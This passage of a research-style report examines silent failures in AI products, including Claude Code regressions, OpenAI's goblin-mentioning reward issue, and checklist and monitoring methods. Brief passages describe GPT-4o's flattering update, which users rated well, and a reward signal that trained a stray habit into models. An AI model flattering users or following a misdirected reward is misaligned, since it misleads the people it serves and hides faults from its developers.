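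Bajaj's dataset has 50 entries, but 14 are composites she constructed from anonymised business cases. She calculates the 53% from the other 36. One of these is the Post Office's Horizon system, which was not AI, but removing it would change the result by only one or two percentage points. A second person checked how she sorted 20 of the incidents into types, but did not check which ones she called silent.

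### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Failures last longer when something prevents the error from reaching a person. Wu divides the cause of nearly every incident into three layers: a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer that keeps people from noticing it.

Eight scripts ran without validation because a line of code was missing (the trigger). A tool repeated the mistake in every script (the amplifier), and the error handling hid it by letting each job continue (the concealer).

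Two days earlier, Wu had found a missing line of this kind in a single script and added it. That removed one trigger, but the tool could still fail in the same way elsewhere. Wu argues that a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers but unlimited triggers, because there will always be another malformed character or forgotten line. Every recurrence in the collection followed a repair that addressed only the trigger.

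The division also fits Claude Code's caching bug. The trigger was a user returning after an hour's break. The amplifier was the setting that kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, and one concealer was the display change that suppressed the bug when staff looked for it. No developer can stop users from taking breaks, so Anthropic had to fix the repeated deletion. It also promised to have more staff use the exact public version, which should remove some differences that can conceal a bug.

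The layers are easier to identify after an incident than before it. Wu and Claude assigned them after each investigation, and another engineer might call the faulty copying tool the trigger. The scheme is still useful because it prompts a team to look for more than one thing to repair.

### A recurring sequence

The table compares the three Claude Code changes with three earlier incidents. Postmortems often give the date a problem was repaired instead of the date it was understood, so some of the times cover both diagnosis and repair.

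| Change | What looked fine | First sign | Time to discovery or repair | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Internal tests, apart from a slight loss | User complaints | 34 days | A trade-off that users disliked |
| Deletion of old reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | Code reviews and tests | Complaints about forgetfulness | 15 days | Deletion at every turn instead of once |
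| Shorter answers in Claude Code, April 2026 | Weeks of evaluations | A broader evaluation | 4 days | One instruction combined with other prompt changes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Scores and user test | Testers' unease, then user feedback | 3 days | Combined reward signals |
| Server change for Claude, August 2025 | Benchmarks and spot checks | User complaints | 30 days | Requests sent to the wrong servers |
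| A note saved by Wu's assistant, 2026 | Each component | Empty replies | 13 hours | A file name with a special function |

These cases suggest a common sequence. A developer makes a change that looks harmless, and it affects only some of the traffic. The resulting complaints look like the usual ones, and the cause lies in how components interact, though each works properly on its own. Only the caching bug and the misrouted requests of 2025 clearly went through every stage. Anthropic says the caching bug lay where Claude Code's handling of context met the API and the model's reasoning.

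Such complaints look like noise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day, and 1% of them lead to a complaint. If a bug raises the complaint rate to 4% in 2,000 of those sessions, the expected daily total rises from 1,000 to 1,060. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 32 a day, and a product launch can move it much more, so nobody is likely to notice the increase.

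Within the affected group, however, complaints rise from 20 to 80, while chance typically moves that number by only four or five. Anyone who counted these sessions separately would easily see the failure, but Anthropic had no reason to separate sessions with an hour's break from the rest until it suspected the cache.

Developers who know that output has become worse still have to find the cause. Gu and colleagues examined how developers did this for 70 resolved silent errors in inference engines. In more than 60% of cases, the developers switched settings on and off or built a small test that reproduced the error, and in about half they compared the engine with another engine. These methods work best when the error appears every time, but the caching bug did not appear every time for Anthropic's staff.

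### Cases that do not fit

Some hidden failures come from training rather than from changes to the surrounding software. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for the investigation into these complaints to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the increase did not seem alarming. OpenAI traced the mentions to their cause only after it released GPT-5.4 and they rose again.

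OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by grouping its answers according to the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The pattern then spread to answers without that personality, possibly because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same pattern.

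This case matches the early part of the sequence, since the reward looked harmless and the effect was concentrated in a small share of answers. But a single reward signal caused the habit. The delay also had a different reason. OpenAI had measured the habit months earlier and not considered it serious.

Complaints can also be very specific. In May 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax published an investigation into why its M2 models could not say the name of the singer Ma Jiaqi. Users had discovered the problem and discussed it on social media, and some developers had tested the tokeniser and the sampling settings themselves. Anyone could type the request and see it fail, so the complaint was clearly different from general dissatisfaction. When MiniMax reproduced the problem, it found that it affected other rare tokens too.

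Sometimes there are many complaints but no large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team at OpenAI, followed reports that the company's programming agent had got worse after a new model arrived in September 2025. The team had seen no decline in quality, either in its own use of the agent or in its main measurements. It moved all of OpenAI's staff to the public setup, made each complaint traceable to the hardware involved, and assigned a group of engineers to spend a week testing possible explanations.

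The team investigating the complaints about Codex found several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. More conversations were growing so long that the program had to replace them with a summary, and performance fell with each summary. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints and that changes in how people used Codex had contributed. The complaints may still have been right, since several small faults can add up to a real decline for some users. But the case shows that a wave of complaints is weak evidence of one hidden bug.

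A change that looks harmless can also cause obvious errors. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that ChatGPT and Codex needed for logins and other functions. Users saw errors during two periods totaling 85 minutes, and OpenAI (2026) reports that everything was working again about three hours after the first errors. The silent cases involved similar mismatches, but they produced plausible answers instead of failed requests.

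Automated tests and code checks can find silent failures before users do. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh report that a stress test exposed their lost-message fault by measuring how well the model kept to its assigned persona. They expect that in ordinary use the fault would have appeared as an occasional, vague, unexplained loss of quality. A contributor found the error in the TRL training library by comparing the code with a published formula, without any complaint about a bad model. Companies usually write public postmortems after customers have noticed a problem, so discoveries like these rarely get one. Published incidents therefore probably overstate how often users find failures first.

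## Why do checklists miss new failures, and what works better?

After repairing a hidden failure, a company usually adds a check to keep it from happening again. After the problems with Claude Code, for example, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the program's system prompt. Over time, such checks grow into a fixed checklist to complete before release. A checklist is good at preventing repeats of past mistakes, but it rarely covers a kind of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

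### The case for checklists

The best experimental evidence for checklists in AI concerns a method called CheckList. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed it as a grid with language abilities, such as handling negation or names, as rows and types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in only one direction, if at all, such as adding an insult to a complaint.

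The researchers used the grid to test commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Each program misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The language model BERT misclassified 84.8% of them, although it correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation.

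Microsoft's team had already tested its program extensively and fixed faults that customers reported. In a session of about five hours with CheckList, the team thought of roughly 30 new tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. In another experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs. Those who received short descriptions of the abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also received software for generating examples found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the descriptions. The difference was large, although each group had only six people.

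Checklists also expose gaps in expert teams' work. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents 28 tests for machine-learning systems at Google and reports on interviews with 36 of the company's teams about them. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered a thousand lines of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Another realised it could not tell if its worldwide service gave poor predictions in a single country.

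*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning as evidence. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the items, which target known, common errors such as data leakage. Such a list is worth having because leakage has affected hundreds of papers. But Kapoor and colleagues note that where people can easily check predictions against later events, doing so is a better test than a checklist.

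In November 2026, the machine-learning architect Karmendra Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommended six checks before release:

1. Test on data that is truly independent of the training data.
2. Report results by subgroup, not only on average.
3. Confirm that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.
4. Try a few hundred difficult examples, including one for every past incident.
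5. Decide how to notice when real inputs change.
6. Release the model gradually, with a tested way to undo the release.

Each check has a named owner and a pass mark, and a model that fails one isn't released. Pandey relies on experience and gives no measurements, but the advice applies to several failures described above. The second check, for example, could have exposed the model that missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

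### What happened in surgery

Surgery has much better data on whether checklists prevent harm. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. Its items include confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after Ontario's hospitals later adopted similar lists.

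| | Eight hospitals worldwide | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the comparison | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, so the data are consistent with a useful effect but not with a halving of the death rate.

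Researchers from both studies later argued about the difference in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study measured results only three months after hospitals introduced the list and included many outpatient operations, which few patients die from. They pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a programme that helped hospitals use the list well. Urbach and Dimick replied that surgical deaths were already falling over time, and that the studies with the largest effects tended to include only hospitals or patients for which staff had completed the list. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that finished a training programme built around the checklist, but did not change across the state as a whole. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse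 Events Inconsistently Improved*, also found mixed results.

Both sides accept that a completed form doesn't prove that a team used the checklist. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. England required the checklist early and gave hospitals little help with it. Haynes and Gawande report that staff there nearly always filled in the form but used the checklist properly in only some places.

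Checklists should suit surgery better than they suit AI. Surgical teams repeat the same steps thousands of times, so they already know most of the dangerous omissions, while the software around a language model can change every week.

### Fifteen incidents that passed every check

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in the personal assistant to measure how well a list of known problems protects against new ones. For each, Wu asked whether the automatic checks in place at the time could have caught it, why they hadn't, and whether checks added afterwards would stop the same kind of failure.

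| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have fully prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks gave a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Later checks would block a recurrence at least in part | 13 of 15 |
| The miss involved a dimension nobody had considered | 12 of 15 |

One developer and an AI collaborator made these judgements about one system. The zero is also partly a selection effect, because Wu's collection contains only failures that got past the checks.

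The 12 unconsidered dimensions are more informative. Improving the existing checks would not have helped with these incidents, because none of the checks covered them. In one incident, the assistant sent empty replies for 13 hours. To catch that failure, a developer would have had to check whether the model could write to a file with a special function, and there is little reason to check this until it happens.

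The figure of 13 is a prediction, but Wu's records give it some support. Wu turned 14 lessons from past incidents into programs that search the whole system for the same mistake, and none of those mistakes had come back by the end of the study. Some mistakes that Wu had fixed in only one place did come back. The study lasted eight weeks, so most of these programs had little time to fail.

### How likely is the next failure to be new?

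A team can estimate from its own records how often a list of known failures will fall short. *STADS* (2018) traces the method to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The statistician I. J. Good later published it. If a team has recorded n failures, and s of them are the only one of their kind, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ s / n

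If 60 of 200 recorded failures are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 60/200, or 30%. This is because a record picked at random from the 200 has a 30% chance of matching none of the other 199, and the 201st failure has nearly the same chance of matching none of the first 200. Even a checklist that covers every recorded kind of failure would therefore miss about three in ten of the next ones.

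The estimate s/n is slightly too high on average. Let p be the chance that any one failure is of a particular kind. That kind contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of s/n, but the chance that it is absent from n records and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the method to reports from people who test software before release. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of a new bug averaged 27.7%. But the "upper bound" in their title holds only on average. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of simulations with 25 reports, so an estimate of 30% doesn't guarantee that the true chance is 30% or less.

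The method needs a record of every time a failure occurs, including repeats. Many bug lists record each bug only once, so every entry counts as the only one of its kind and the estimate is always 100%. The estimate also depends on how failures are grouped into kinds. Only one of Wu's five classes contains a single incident, so using those classes gives an estimate of 1/22, or about 5%. But Wu also reports that silent failure never appeared twice in the same form, and if each form is a separate kind, the estimate is 100%. A team should therefore count two failures as the same kind if the same check would catch both.

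The real danger is larger than the estimate for two other reasons. The records include only failures that somebody noticed, and the calculation assumes that future failures will come from the same source as past ones, but a new model or a new group of users can change that source. Even an estimate of zero doesn't rule out new failures, for the same reason that the rule of three leaves some risk after a test that finds no failures.

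### Interactions between settings

New kinds of failure often come from parts that work separately but not together. Consider a system with 20 settings that each have two options. It has 190 pairs of settings and four combinations for each pair, which makes 760 pairwise cases. The number of complete configurations is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Eight runs can test every pairwise combination of 20 on/off settings, even though testing every full configuration is impractical. There are 760 pairwise combinations, and each run covers 190 of them, one for each pair of settings. In the first run, every setting is off. In the other seven, each setting is on exactly four times, and no two settings are on in the same four runs. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven. Any two settings are both on at least once, because two groups of four runs must overlap when there are only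 seven runs. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because their groups are the same size but not identical. The first run covers the case in which both are off.

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that needs three or more conditions. Wu describes a failure that needed four, in a tool meant to keep the assistant's job schedule consistent. The tool created duplicate entries three times before Wu stopped it from making changes during an audit. Testing random configurations helps find such failures. If a failure needs a particular combination of five settings with two options each, one random configuration has a 1 in 32 chance of matching it, and 100 have about a 96% chance of matching it at least once.

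The main obstacle is therefore that a team can vary only the conditions it has thought of, not that there are too many configurations to test. Claude Code's caching bug appeared after a break of more than an hour, so testing a million configurations without a pause that long would not have exposed it. The team also has to recognise the failure when it occurs. If the only symptom is a slight drop in accuracy, detecting it may take thousands of questions per configuration.

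Every new check is another part that can interact with the others, as Wu's scheduling tool did. Wu's rule is therefore to try to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one, and to keep each piece of information in one place so that two copies can't conflict.

### Checks that pass without checking

A check can become too easy to be useful. A modern language model would probably handle the sentence about the awful plane easily, so a perfect score on tests from 2020 now carries little information. Checklist items also reflect the system as it was when someone wrote them.

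Sixty-seven of Wu's checks had never worked. A settings file stored their code in one field, but the program that ran the checks read a different one. It found no code there, and running empty code produces no error, so all 67 checks passed for months. They made up about 8% of the 827 checks in the system at the end of the study. In another case, the program that summarised the results counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that every rule held.

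People can also tick an item that they haven't tested. Pandey has seen teams discover during an incident that their "instant rollback", the procedure for restoring the previous version, took 40 minutes and three approvals. The procedure existed and was on the list, but nobody had timed it.

A broader list doesn't solve these problems. Vinay names fifteen failure modes of language-model systems, including contradictory instructions and outputs that break a company's rules. Categories this wide could cover most of the incidents described above, but a developer can't work out from them which test to run. A narrow item such as "no file named HEARTBEAT.md contains text" is easy to test but catches almost no other failure.

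### Finding failures that are not on the list

Some methods can expose a failure that nobody described in advance. The evidence for them comes from different systems, so we can't use it to rank them, but they differ in the resources they need and the failures they miss.

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Running a second system | Errors that both systems share |
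| Deliberate fault injection | Engineers' time and some risk to the system | Faults that nobody thinks to inject |
| Staged release | Slower releases and two versions to run | Rare faults and harm outside the measurements |
| Continuous tests on live systems | Test requests and time to investigate alarms | Faults that the test requests don't trigger |
| Scheduled reading of outputs | Staff time | Rare errors and convincing ones |
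| User reports | Harm to users before the repair | Faults that users can't see or don't mind |
| Shared incident records | Writing reports and admitting mistakes | Faults that nobody has noticed |

A reference supplies an expected answer for cases that nobody wrote a test for. The program by Gu and colleagues found most of the engine errors in its trial this way. Breck and colleagues recommend the same approach for a model's inputs, which many systems prepare with one program during training and a faster one in live use. Engineers can save a sample of live inputs and also run it through the training program, and the two results should match exactly. Breck and colleagues call this perhaps the most important test on their list and the one that the fewest teams use, although such mismatches had caused problems for many of them.

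Testers can also compare a model's outputs on two versions of the same input. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in messages to airlines, Google's program changed its output for 20.8% of them. This test needs no labels, because changing the city shouldn't change the output. But it misses cases where the model is wrong about both versions in the same way.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see whether an alarm goes off. Wu does this with every new check, and discovered the 67 empty checks when a new one didn't react to the fault it was meant to catch. Wu also staged 16 failures in the assistant, ten of them copies of past incidents. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after Wu added some for the failures they missed at first, so the result is little evidence that they would catch a new failure.

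Developers can use the same idea to test a measurement. Breck and colleagues suggest giving a small group of users a model that has been made worse on purpose, to find out whether the scores developers compute before release predict what users experience. The drawback is that those users get worse service for a while.

### Staged releases and continuous tests

In shadow mode, a new model receives real requests but users never see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Many of the Google teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed used canary releases, usually because their software made them easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to try again. Canary releases also reveal problems long after the decisions that caused them.

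A small release limits the damage from a fault but delays its discovery if the fault is rare. In a service with 100,000 sessions a day, a fault that affects one session in 50,000 appears about twice a day after a full release. If only 1% of sessions get the new version, the fault appears once every 50 days on average, so a team that widens the release after a week without seeing it has learned almost nothing about whether it exists.

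A staged release also depends on what the team measures. OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users, and the results looked good because those users liked it. Anthropic now plans gradual releases with a waiting period for any change that could make Claude less capable. But someone has to recognise that risk beforehand, and Anthropic had intended its deletion of old reasoning to improve efficiency.

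Continuous tests look for changes that nobody announced. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a live model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. Some services also report the logarithms of the probabilities for the most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. If the averages for two tokens move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.45 and −1.35, the mean difference is

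(0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.10

To see whether chance could explain the difference of 0.10, they shuffle the requests between the two periods many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by at least that much, the model has probably changed.

Running this test every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Two existing methods, which need many more tokens, would cost $146 and $332. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the test separated altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 and 0.878 for the other two methods. Its lead over the better of those two is uncertain. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live services for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 services at the host Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes.

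Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter report the probabilities the test needs. The test also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a decline, so someone has to investigate each alarm. Because it uses a one-letter prompt, it can miss faults that appear only in long conversations or in other software. It would not have detected the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which didn't affect Anthropic's API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also addresses cheap monitoring, and includes system prompt changes among those a monitor may have to detect.

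### Readers, users and shared records

Wu spends half an hour each week reading the assistant's messages, and kept finding more silent failures this way than the automatic checks did. Wu does no programming during the review and looks for unnecessary alerts, late messages, a lack of useful information and poor replies. However, Wu knew what the assistant was supposed to produce, and a reader without that knowledge could easily accept something well written but made up.

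Reading replies works best for finding frequent faults. Someone who reads 50 replies a week will wait 20 weeks on average to see an error that occurs in one reply out of 1,000. Developers may also use a product differently from their customers. One of the Google teams relied heavily on its own informal use of its product. Breck and colleagues considered this poor protection for users unlike the team.

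Users often notice such failures first. Anthropic credits its repairs of Claude Code to people who sent feedback through the program or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. A general complaint that the model has got worse is much harder to use. A product can attach the version and settings to each report so that engineers can see whether complaints cluster. But users can't report a security weakness they don't notice, and they may give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer.

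A failure that is new to one team may be familiar to another, so shared records can reduce the number of failures that take teams by surprise. In Britain, staff reported 135,247 incidents in surgical specialties to a national system in the year to March 2008, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Bajaj's collection of public AI incidents, by comparison, has 36 real cases. A larger collection doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it, and companies have reasons to withhold embarrassing or commercially sensitive details.

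Wu argues that an incident report should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, since these facts show where the monitoring was weak. A shared record should also count repeat occurrences instead of merging them into one entry. Its users could then use the Good–Turing estimate to see whether new kinds of failure were becoming rarer.
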